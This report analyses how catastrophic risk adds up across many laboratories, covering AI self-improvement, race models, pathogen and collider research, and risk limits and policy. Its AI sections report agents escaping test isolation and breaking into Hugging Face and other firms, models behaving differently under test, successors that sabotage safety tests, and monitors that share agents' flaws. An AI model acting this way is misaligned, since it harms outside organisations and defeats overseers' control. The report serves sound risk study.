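where λ measures how much extra labour helps and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, L rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β, or in other words if their ratio, r, is above one.

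At the central estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling every 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half. But the estimates are uncertain, because they come from three areas of AI research, and in two of them the 90% interval for r includes values below one, at which progress would slow down.

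*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a "misalignment cycle". In this cycle, an AI system with goals that its makers didn't intend helps to train its successor, passes on its faults and sabotages the tests that would reveal them. The argument requires the probability of an irreversible loss of control, which at worst could mean human extinction, rather than the probability that AI improves quickly.

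### How much of the research AI does now

Developers report that AI already does most of the routine work. All the figures in the table are self-reported.

| Measure | Developer | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of newly merged code written by Claude, its AI model | Anthropic | over 80% in May 2026, over 90% in November |
| Share of research work that Claude "leads", under high-level supervision | Anthropic | about 1% in early 2026, 26% in August |
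| AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time | Anthropic | about 30,000 |
| Days of agent work for each day of human work in research | OpenAI | 5.7 |

The amount of code written is a poor measure of progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but its models aren't improving eight times as fast. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its results in November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI, but called that figure uncertain.

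People still run the process of improving AI. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's finding that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. Anthropic's staff guessed in informal polls that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

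### What counts as one trial

A trial could be a developer's year of work, a training run or a single session by an agent, and the choice greatly changes the apparent risk.

| Trial | What can go wrong afresh | What the trials have in common |
|---|---|---|
| One developer for one year | security, staffing, the set-up of tests | training methods |
| One training run | what the new model happens to learn | methods and much of the data |
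| One agent session | what the agent does in that session | the model itself |

Anthropic's monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, according to the company's figures in Pistillo and colleagues. So Anthropic's agents must produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, or 2.6 to 5.2 billion a year. If each had even a one-in-a-billion chance of ending in a serious break-in, Anthropic should expect between two and six break-ins a year, and at least one would be close to certain.

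Any safety standard therefore needs a defined unit of activity. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from species-threatening AI. If that rate applied to each transcript, Anthropic alone could have 260 to 520 such accidents a year, whereas if it applied to each year of one developer's work, ten developers would have a total risk of 1 in 100,000 over ten years.

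A developer's year is the natural counterpart of a laboratory-year. It is also a more practical unit than a session, because sessions that run the same model are far from independent, while two developers at least have separate staff, security and test systems.

### Chance risk and the shared unknown

Suppose each laboratory has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing an irreversible loss of control through some separate accident, such as a leaked model. Suppose also a 5% chance that current training methods can't produce controllable systems at all, in which case each laboratory adds a further 10% risk per year. These numbers are invented to show how differently the two kinds of risk grow.

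| Laboratory-years | E from accidents alone | E from the shared unknown alone | E from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 5.9% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 5.0% | 14% |

At first, nearly all the risk comes from the shared unknown. That risk then levels off, while the risk from accidents keeps accumulating. The total after 100 laboratory-years is 5.9%, but compounding the first year's 0.5% as if every year were independent would give about 40%.

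The comparison with colliders is limited because the laws of physics stay the same, while AI models change every few months, and a method that controls one generation may fail on a more capable one. Pistillo and colleagues document that leading developers admit nobody has solved this problem. If ten successive generations each brought an independent 5% chance that control fails, E could reach 40%. The true ceiling is probably lower because successive generations have much in common, but success in controlling weaker models doesn't establish that stronger ones can be controlled.

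If the danger comes with each new generation of AI, doubling the pace of progress doubles the yearly risk but doesn't change the total risk incurred in reaching a given level of capability. Faster progress does increase that total if it leaves safety researchers too little time between generations.

### Many copies, and a series that can end

When 30,000 agents run on a handful of models, a flaw in one model is present in thousands of them. This is an extreme example of a common cause of failure. For a given average risk, shared flaws make failures rarer and larger.

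A flaw that an agent shares with its monitor also weakens the checks on the agent. Developers rely on AI monitors to watch their agents, and people at Anthropic read only about 50 of the flagged transcripts a week, or roughly one transcript in every one to two million. Suppose a monitor normally misses 1 harmful act in 100. If one flaw causes a tenth of the harmful acts and also makes the monitor miss all of them, the monitor misses nearly 11 in 100. A monitor built on the same model as the agent seems especially likely to share its flaws.

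A runaway success would also end the series of trials, for good or ill. Suppose that each laboratory-year has a 1% chance of producing a runaway system that escapes control and a 4% chance of producing one that people do control, and that either would decide the matter for everyone else. Then one ending in five is a disaster:

E = 1% / (1% + 4%) = 20%

With enough time, the chance of catastrophe is 20% whether there are two developers or two hundred. Extra developers only make the outcome come sooner, unless they change the odds of catastrophe versus controlled success. If a controlled success doesn't stop the other developers, the trials continue and the risk keeps adding up.

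### Racing to the precipice

Extra developers could well change those odds. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team then picks a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

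A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is zero, the teams don't care which of them wins, and if e is one, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses its best level of safety given what the others choose, a situation economists call a Nash equilibrium.

The simplest case is the one in which nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount d weighs two effects:

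- Its chance of winning rises by d/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the gain is d × se/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added d to the risk of disaster. The cost is d/n.

The two balance when s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With μ and e both equal to one, the chance is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so has less reason to worry about the consequences of winning, but cutting corners helps it just as much.

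The table applies the model's formulas to teams with an enmity of 0.5. Each cell gives the chance of disaster, first for two teams, then for five.

| Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0%, 60% | 56%, 72% | 42%, 67% |
| 2 | 0%, 20% | 19%, 44% | 23%, 45% |
| 5 | 0%, 0% | 3.0%, 1.3% | 9.7%, 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but the reverse is true in the middle column when skill matters enough. There, each team knows only its own skill and takes risks if it is weak. Five teams are less likely than two to all be weak, so the winner is more likely to be a strong team that didn't need to take risks. At this level of enmity, five teams become safer than two once μ exceeds about 3.8.

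The model also implies that the race is safest when teams don't know how close it is, since knowing gives them more reason to cut corners. Anthropic made a related argument when it redacted much of METR's evidence. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that publishing the evidence "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

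Only one AI is tested in this model, so adding teams increases the risk of that one trial, not the number of trials. The model therefore gives a reason not to treat p as fixed while n grows, but its percentages aren't forecasts. It assumes that every team knows exactly how dangerous its own shortcuts are, which is optimistic given the unilateralist's curse. It also assumes that the first success decides the outcome. Anthropic, at least, takes that possibility seriously, since it has written that an early advantage could grow into "a durable lead in AI itself".

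Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce the danger by merging, building trust or agreeing to be more careful than they otherwise would be in a race. A test of the last idea began in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while the head of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump opposed it.

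### How fast the number of capable actors can grow

Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which nobody can recall once others have copied them. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that the best of these lag the best closed models by four months. If five developers reached a dangerous capability and each had a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe a year, their combined annual risk would be 0.05%. If 200 organisations could run an open-weight equivalent four months later, with the same risk each, the combined annual risk would rise to 2%.

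Downloading a model doesn't provide the computers needed to improve it, which should keep n well below the number of people with a copy. But this barrier may not be very high. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers, a group with a thousandth of OpenAI's computing power could run the equivalent of 20,000 of them. The leading developers employ only thousands of people.

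The gap may also be longer than four months. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released when METR reported on them, so outsiders were further behind its internal systems than behind its products. Chan and colleagues point out that the spread of models could also stop a single company or state from gaining overwhelming power, a benefit that the arithmetic leaves out.

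### The incidents of 2026

AI agents caused a series of security incidents in 2026 that count as precursor events. Pistillo and colleagues class them as "bounded" losses of control, meaning events that could do great damage but that people can still contain. They and Chan and colleagues cite cases from four developers and one government tester:

- **OpenAI.** In July, about 1,200 agents were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test in isolation from one another. They coordinated, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 joined the attack, by METR's count, and METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Other OpenAI agents interfered with US government websites, infiltrated an Australian one, used a German wiki as a message board and reached an outside chatbot.
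- **Anthropic.** The company disclosed three real-world incidents that began in its cybersecurity tests. The news agency Anadolu reported that the tests were misconfigured and that the models breached three organisations.
- **Google.** Its Gemini model hacked three companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report.
- **Meta.** The company said that its AI had hacked another company.
- **The UK's AI Security Institute.** This government body reported unsanctioned behaviour by agents during its own cybersecurity testing.

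Excluding the government websites, that makes eight break-ins, but probably fewer independent failures. The Hugging Face break-in counts once, however many agents took part, just as several workers infected in one laboratory accident count as one escape. Several of the break-ins also began in tests that had agents attack computers without sealing the agents off from real computers. If two developers hired the same contractor to run such tests, one mistake in the contractor's set-up could cause incidents at both, and counting them separately would exaggerate how often such mistakes happen.

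### Why the incidents don't give a rate

Calculating the risk per run requires knowing how many runs went without incident. Anthropic's three incidents would imply a risk of 0.3% per run if there were 1,000 comparable test runs, and 3 in a million if there were a million. Dividing by the number of all its transcripts would give about 1 in a billion, but most of those sessions are ordinary work in which nobody told the agent to attack anything.

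The numerator, the number of incidents, is uncertain too. People see so few transcripts that some incidents may have gone unnoticed, and a developer that looks harder will find more. As with reports of laboratory accidents, a rising count may reflect better detection rather than growing danger.

Test conditions can also mislead in either direction. An agent told to break into computers is more likely to hack a real company than one fixing software, so the incidents may exaggerate the risk in normal use. But tests may also make a model look safer than it is. Pistillo and colleagues say that models increasingly recognise when they are in a test and change their behaviour, and that standard tests failed to tell ordinary models apart from one that Anthropic had trained to be misaligned.

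Even with a good incident rate, calculating the risk would still require the chance that a break-in grows into something people can't stop, much as a calculation based on lab escapes requires the chance that an escape causes a pandemic. There is some evidence about the first step toward that outcome. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which concluded that agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, a group of agents running without human knowledge. No one knows how often such a group could survive discovery and do lasting harm, and there are no past outbreaks from which to estimate this.

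### What developers' own ratings would need to show

Developers assess their own risks, but they often judge whether a threshold has been crossed rather than estimate a probability. Under Anthropic's safety policy, for example, the company judges whether AI has "dramatically accelerated" its progress. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a small staff survey with badly framed questions, and it overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

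METR then found that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. By November, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that month that it might cross the threshold soon. Both of METR's criticisms imply that Anthropic had made the acceleration look less concerning than it was.

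Adding up the risk across developers requires an estimate for each one. If "low risk" means a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an irreversible loss of control, and accidents at different developers are independent, ten developers have a 9.5% chance of at least one such loss in ten years. Keeping that total to 1% requires each developer to keep its annual risk to 1 in 10,000. Experience can't confirm a risk that low, because by the rule of three it would take 30,000 laboratory-years without such a loss, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta together complete four a year.

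So any such rating has to depend on a safety argument, which may be wrong. Suppose each developer claims a negligible risk, but its argument has a 10% chance of being unsound, in which case the true risk is 1% a year. The chance of at least one disaster among ten developers over ten years would then be 9.2% if their arguments fail independently and 6.3% if they all rely on the same argument. The 10% and the 1% are only illustrations, but either total is far above what the individual claims imply.

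### The case against a runaway

Sceptics doubt that the feedback loop would run away at all, and Chan and colleagues themselves list many of the obstacles that sceptics cite. Ideas have become harder to find in many fields. Experiments need computing power, and the limited data suggest that a software-only explosion is impossible if those experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain even today's pace beyond 2028. In subjects such as biology, an AI system can't check its ideas as quickly as it can in mathematics or programming.

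The estimates of r may also be too high. They come from years in which computing power and software advanced together, so some of the gains counted as software progress may have come from more powerful computers. But the estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training run, which would bias them downward. Economists have tested the underlying equations on growth of a few per cent a year, not on the explosive growth they are meant to predict here.

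Time is another obstacle. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord argues that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and that the time needed for one trip around the feedback loop is pivotal. In Chan and colleagues' figures, the doublings take 4.5 months, then 3.4, then 2.6, but a major training run can take three months or more. By the third doubling, the schedule works only if each run delivers more than one doubling or if developers can improve a model without a full new run. Developers can already make some improvements without a full run, but nobody knows how far this can go.

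Work that AI can't do also limits how much it can speed up research. If AI made 90% of the research instantaneous and the other 10% took as long as before, the whole process would be only ten times faster. Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person, so removing every wait would make them at most five times faster. These waits also give developers a strong reason to take people out of the process, which worries Pistillo and colleagues.

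The evidence of acceleration also has weaknesses. METR measured progress with Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which covers tasks that are easy to check and so may exaggerate real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Salvaggio points out that METR has close ties to the industry, that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the most useful evidence, and that the company was about to sell shares, hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. KSL notes that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic writes that recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its successors without people, has not arrived and "is not inevitable".

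These are strong reasons to doubt a forecast of explosive growth within a year or two. In the compounding argument, they lower the chance, for every developer at once, that the shared danger exists. They do less to reduce the risk from accidents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without an intelligence explosion, and a chain of serious failures could begin with systems that improve at an ordinary pace.

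### Do pauses and fixes show learning?

A more hopeful reading of 2026 is that the industry is learning as aviation did, by investigating failures before they become worse. The incidents did limited harm, and outside investigators examined the most serious one. Axios reported that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, and Reuters reported that the company later shelved a model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and 1,386 employees of leading developers signed a statement about pacing the technology.

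If this learning is fast enough, the long-run risk could be small. If the whole industry's risk of an irreversible loss of control started at 1% a year and halved every year, it would never add up to more than 2%. But growth in the use of agents can offset safety improvements, just as growth in the number of laboratories can. If the number of agent sessions doubles, halving the risk per session only keeps the yearly total constant. For the total to fall, safety has to improve faster than the use of agents grows.

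The record so far is too short to show whether the argument applies to self-improving AI. OpenAI's agents were still getting past their restrictions in September, two months after the Hugging Face attack. That could mean the first fixes were too narrow, or that the company had become better at noticing such behaviour. Anthropic's models were improving at twice their former pace while its chief executive was calling for restraint. A fall in reported incidents would not settle the question by itself, because there would also be fewer reports if agents had learned to hide their misbehaviour.

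## How small should one laboratory's risk be, and who counts the total?

If the world accepts a yearly risk R of some disaster, and n equally safe laboratories do the work that could cause it, each laboratory may take a yearly risk of about R/n, because the total risk is at most the sum of the individual risks. This allowance shrinks as more laboratories join the field, so a laboratory can exceed it without changing anything it does.

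Suppose governments agreed to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a pandemic caused by research, which comes to 1% over a century. Suppose also that one escape in ten starts a pandemic.

| Laboratories | Yearly allowance for each, pandemic | Yearly allowance for each, escape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |

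The laboratories in the running example, each with an escape risk of 1 in 10,000, would meet this limit if there were ten of them and exceed it tenfold if there were a hundred. At the 0.2% escape rate that most published estimates use, a single laboratory would have twice the risk allowed for the whole world. Nobody could show from the field's record that it was within the limit, because by the rule of three that would take 3,000 years without an escape anywhere. This is true however many laboratories there are, since with more of them experience builds up faster but the risk at each one must be shown to be smaller.

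The shares don't have to be equal. Only the total matters, so one laboratory can take a double share if another takes none, and a regulator could give larger shares to the most valuable work. But any division raises questions of fairness. *Gain-of-Function Research* says a risky study is harder to justify if the danger falls on people who are unlikely to benefit, and it reports a concern that requiring the highest level of containment would shut out less wealthy countries. Giving shares to whichever laboratories start first would probably shut those countries out too.

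Dividing the total acceptable risk by the number of laboratories makes sense only when the risk comes from chance. When many experiments rely on the same safety argument, as collider experiments do, the limit should apply to that argument rather than to each experiment.

### Does one more laboratory make a difference?

A laboratory might answer that its own share is too small to matter. The formula for E gives the exact size of that share. Before the extra laboratory-year, the chance of no event is 1 − E. Afterwards it is (1 − E)(1 − p), so the cumulative probability has risen by

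(1 − E) − (1 − E)(1 − p) = p(1 − E)

When E is small, this is almost all of p, so the other laboratories barely reduce the extra risk, even though they make it look small by comparison. For example, if they have a 1% chance of causing the disaster, one more laboratory-year adds 99% of the risk it would add if nobody else were doing the work.

In the running example, a hundred laboratories have a 39% chance of at least one escape in fifty years. If one of them had never opened, the chance would be 0.3 percentage points lower, so that laboratory has about a 1 in 330 chance of making the difference between some escape and none. If it were the only laboratory, the chance of an escape would be 1 in 200.

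"It will happen anyway" is a better excuse, but only when E is close to one. After 50,000 laboratory-years in the example, one more adds less than a hundredth of p to the probability of a disaster. Even then, the excuse works only for a terminal disaster, because if the disaster can happen again, each additional laboratory-year still raises the expected number of events by the full p.

### Limits that scientists have proposed

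Very few scientists have said how large a risk of ending the world they would accept. The best-known figure is three in a million, from Arthur Compton, who led part of the wartime atomic bomb project. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had been higher than that. He told her that it would have been better to accept Nazi rule than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* points out that, with 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a limit of three in a million allows about 7,000 expected deaths.

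Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical physicists, dismissed the figure and called ignition of the atmosphere "simply impossible". His objection to the estimate doesn't settle whether three in a million would be a sensible limit for a real danger. Kent assumes that Compton, who never corrected Buck's account, thought it was, at least in wartime.

Kent wanted a limit that didn't depend on one scientist's judgement, and began with expected deaths. Society normally treats losing N lives as at least N times as bad as losing one. On that principle, the 120 expected deaths that the bound for RHIC allows are no more acceptable than 120 certain ones. Kent guesses that most people would have tolerated fewer than about ten certain deaths for the experiment. To keep expected deaths below one, the risk has to be below 1 in 6 billion.

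His stricter limit comes from British radiation policy. As Kent summarizes it, a nuclear waste site may not impose a risk above 1 in a million per year of an accident that kills about five people. That is 5 in a million expected deaths a year. Dividing by a world population of 6 billion gives the equivalent limit for killing everyone:

0.000005 / 6,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 10^15 per year

Counting future people as well makes the limit far stricter. Kent assumes 10 billion people at a time, living 100 years each, for the billion years that the Earth may remain habitable. That makes 10^17 lives, ten million times as many as are at stake today, and lowers the limit to 1 in 10^22.

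The table compares these limits. The last column shows the total risk if a hundred projects each took the maximum risk allowed once, and the risks were independent.

| Limit | Applies to | Expected deaths among people then alive | Total for a hundred projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (the computer scientist Scott Aaronson) | powerful AI, if it answered humanity's greatest questions | 160 million | 87% |
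| 3 in a million (Compton) | the first atomic bomb | 7,000 | 0.03% |
| 2 in 100 million (the bound that Dar and colleagues called safe) | ten years of RHIC | 120 | 2 in a million |
| 1 in 6 billion (Kent, expected deaths) | one experiment | 1 | 1 in 60 million |
| 1 in 10^15 (Kent, radiation policy) | one year of an experiment | 0.000006 | 1 in 10^13 |

Each of these limits applies to a single project. Aaronson was discussing one momentous choice when he said his limit "might be as high as" 2%, and that figure would be absurd as a standing allowance for each developer. Even the radiation standard applies to one site at a time, so a country with more sites accepts more risk.

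### Objections to strict limits

Kent accepts as partly fair the criticism that his limits leave out the benefits of the research. The chance that a collider leads to a discovery that saves many lives could easily exceed 1 in 10^15. Such benefits can show that a risk is worth taking, but not that it is negligible. Kent's comparison with 120 certain deaths also takes benefits into account already, because he argues that no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, even knowing what physicists hoped to learn.

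The tenth laboratory to study a question will often repeat or slightly extend what the first nine found, while adding almost as much risk as the first did. A field's benefits can therefore outweigh its risks with three laboratories but not with thirty, even if all thirty are equally careful. Exceptions include a newcomer with a new idea and a laboratory that checks an important result.

Some physicists and officials defended colliders by comparing them with existing dangers. An asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, which suggests a natural extinction risk of between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 million a year. Under the "asteroid test", an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than this natural risk. Kent replies that an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year would get little sympathy for pointing out that far more people die of natural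 causes. If the test is valid at all, it must also be applied to the total risk from all experiments, not to each one separately. A hundred experiments could each pass with a yearly risk of 1 in a billion, yet together they would be at least ten times as dangerous as the asteroid.

Strict limits could also halt research. Kent thinks it is too early to assume they would, since more theoretical work and a cautious series of preliminary experiments could have tightened the bounds on RHIC's risk considerably. His argument is plausible for physics but not for pathogen research. For a pandemic that kills 140 million people, the radiation standard would allow a yearly risk of about 1 in 28 trillion. Even Fouchier's estimate for the Rotterdam laboratory, which his critics consider far too low, is more than 800 times higher. Kent's standard would effectively ban this research, so anyone who wants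 some of it to continue has to weigh its benefits.

Temporary halts have done less damage than people feared. After the 1974 pause in recombinant DNA work, biologists resumed most of the experiments under guidelines that became looser with experience. Paul Berg, who had led the call for the halt, said in 2007 that he and his colleagues had overestimated the risks, but that caution was sensible when they had no data.

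The most basic objection is that tiny probabilities shouldn't govern choices. Americans hardly think about shark attacks, which kill about 1 in 50 million of them in a typical year. And if we count every future person, almost any risk can outweigh almost any benefit. AI Impacts cites estimates of the future population that range from 10^13 to 10^54. With those estimates, Compton's three-in-a-million risk would mean between 30 million and 3 × 10^48 expected deaths. It is reasonable to distrust a method whose answer varies that much.

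But a rule of ignoring small probabilities gives different answers depending on how people divide the risk. If each laboratory ignores any yearly risk below 1 in a million, then over a million laboratory-years just under that threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one laboratory causes the disaster. Anyone who uses such a threshold should apply it to the whole field over a fixed period. A better reason not to rely on limits like 1 in 10^15 is that no safety argument is reliable enough to prove an experiment meets them, as the collider debate showed.

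### Is the pathogen research worth its risk?

Lipsitch and Galvani doubt the two main benefits claimed for research that makes flu viruses more transmissible. Supporters say it could show which mutations to look for in wild viruses and help manufacturers prepare vaccines in advance.

Surveillance in 2014 was too slow to make much use of a list of mutations. From 2008 to 2013, countries reported more than 1,580 outbreaks of dangerous bird flu, but the main public database received only about 1,400 full or partial genetic sequences of H5N1 from birds. Most were over eight months old when they became public. The mutations may not be reliable warning signs either, because their effects depend on the rest of the virus. Some changes that had helped one H5N1 strain bind to human cells no longer did so when researchers put them into more recent strains. Governments had also been slow to act on much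 stronger warnings. Most live bird markets in China stayed open even though another bird flu, H7N9, was already infecting people there.

Vaccine developers told critics of the research that they had made many vaccines without understanding in detail how a virus spreads. An experiment also explores only a few of the ways a virus might adapt to people, so the next pandemic virus may adapt in a different way.

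Lipsitch and Galvani recommend computer modelling, experiments on parts of a virus instead of the whole, and studies of seasonal strains, to which most people have some immunity. These methods are usually cheaper, so researchers can test more variants. They also favour work on a universal flu vaccine. They admit that fully understanding transmission will eventually require studies with intact viruses. Their evidence on surveillance is old, and faster sequencing has probably weakened that part of their argument.

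The opposing group, Scientists for Science, which included the leaders of the two ferret studies, argued that nobody can weigh risks and benefits accurately when results are so often unexpected. That is true, but one can still estimate how large the benefit would have to be. Natural flu pandemics occur in about 3.3% of years. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, ten laboratories have a 0.1% to 1% chance per year of causing a pandemic. To prevent as many pandemics as they caused, they would have to stop between 3% and 30% of the natural ones, assuming that both kinds are equally deadly. At Fouchier's rate, stopping 1 in 100 million would be enough. A modest contribution to preparedness would therefore justify the work if Fouchier's estimate is right, but probably not if Lipsitch and Inglesby's is.

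### If the work moves elsewhere

A country that bans risky research might only drive it abroad. Suppose a fraction s of the banned work moves to laboratories that are m times as dangerous. The risk after the ban is s × m times what it was before, so the ban reduces risk only if s × m is below one. If the new laboratories are three times as dangerous, the risk rises by 50% when half the work moves and falls by 70% when a tenth does.

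Nobody has measured either number for pathogen research. Much of this research needs expensive buildings, trained staff and public grants, which should keep s well below one, at least in the short run. Continuing the work can also spread it, because published methods and sequences help less careful laboratories repeat an experiment. Possible displacement is a good reason to seek agreements with other countries, but it doesn't show that a national limit is useless.

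A scientist who says "someone else will do it if I don't" is making the same argument with s equal to one. Refusing then changes nothing if the replacement would be just as careful, and increases the risk if the replacement would be less careful. But in a small field of specialists, the scientist can rarely be sure that anyone would step in.

### American policy from 2014 to 2026

The United States has tried several ways of controlling pathogen research, but it has always judged projects one at a time or banned whole categories. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) traces the earlier stages. In 2013 the health department set conditions for funding experiments that could make H5N1 spread between mammals. Its reviewers had to consider each proposal alongside the department's other research on the virus, which is the closest any of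 these policies came to adding up the total risk.

The funding pause on influenza, SARS and MERS experiments began in October 2014, after the accidents at government laboratories. The health department ended its pause in December 2017, when it adopted a new review system. A project could go ahead only if its benefits justified its risks, no safer method would do as well, and the virus it created was a credible source of a future pandemic. Epstein calls this last condition the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important, because a virus that would never arise in nature can cause a pandemic only if the research goes wrong.

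The department reviewed four projects in seven years. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Either many respondents misunderstood the definition or, as Epstein fears, most of the relevant work escaped review. Either way, the officials responsible for the risk didn't know n.

A broader policy published in May 2024 dropped the "No Blue Sky" principle, an omission Epstein finds hard to explain. On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that led agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function" research and called for new rules. The new rules came out in July 2026. The United States Government (2026) declared that some research should not take place "domestically or abroad in any circumstance".

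The new policy bans federal funding for seven categories of experiment, whatever the pathogen. These include making a pathogen more transmissible and reviving extinct ones such as the 1918 flu virus. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), borderline projects can still get funding after a single, government-wide independent body reviews them. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy is due to start in mid-November 2026, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026).

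One advantage of a ban over case-by-case review is that nobody has to estimate p or count laboratories, but a ban also treats unequal risks alike. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the reaction among scientists, 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, said the policy could prove too lax or too strict. The biosafety expert Gigi Gronvall accused the government of trying to scare scientists away from all research on infectious disease. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the ban and praises the separate review of borderline cases, since no list can anticipate every experiment.

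The independent body could add up the risk across all the projects it sees, if the government asked it to, but it would miss most privately funded work. The new rules require institutions that take federal money to monitor some of their other research, but full control of private laboratories would need a new law from Congress.

A separate draft policy from NIH (2026) may lead to better accident data. It would require institutions that NIH supports to report every confirmed or potential laboratory-acquired infection, and every incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4. The current rules cover only research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. The change would improve the count of infections used to calculate the infection rate, though only for NIH-supported institutions.

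### Is there a worldwide limit?

No international body limits how many laboratories work with potential pandemic pathogens or how many experiments they do. There is no such limit for AI or particle colliders either, though cost limits the number of colliders. In 2014, Lipsitch and Galvani called for an international agreement on acceptable risk, but governments have not reached one.

Smallpox is a partial exception. By international agreement, only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, may keep the live virus, and a World Health Organization committee reviews proposed research on it. This shows that countries can agree to allow very few laboratories when a disease has disappeared from nature and few scientists need the virus. But such a limit is hard to enforce. In 2014, staff at the NIH found forgotten vials of smallpox that should have been removed or destroyed 35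 years earlier.

Scientists have also stopped work voluntarily. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers agreed to pause experiments that could make H5N1 spread between mammals, and the pause lasted a year. But the decision to resume was made by the people who wanted to do the work. Kent argues that experts with no stake in an experiment should take part in setting the limit, well before anyone proposes to run it.

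Courts are badly placed to add up the risk from many laboratories because they rule on one dispute at a time, though they are independent and many can stop an activity that endangers life. Johnson adds that they may struggle to find disinterested experts, since about half of the world's particle physicists do research at CERN and most others know people who do.

### Making laboratories pay for the risk

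In *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie suggest charging for risk instead of rationing it. They observe that the American review of flu research quantified the risks but only described the benefits, so the two could not be compared directly. Under their proposal, an assessor needs to quantify only the risk. The assessor converts it into a sum of money, which the laboratory's funder adds to the cost of the project. The funder then decides whether the research is worth the full price.

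The price is the probability of the disaster multiplied by the damage. If a pandemic would cost the world $10 trillion (an invented figure), a laboratory with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing one would owe $100 million a year. Halving its risk would save it $50 million a year, a strong reason to buy better equipment or choose a safer method. Because expected losses add up, all the laboratories' payments together equal the expected damage from the whole field. No one has to know how many laboratories there are to set each one's payment.

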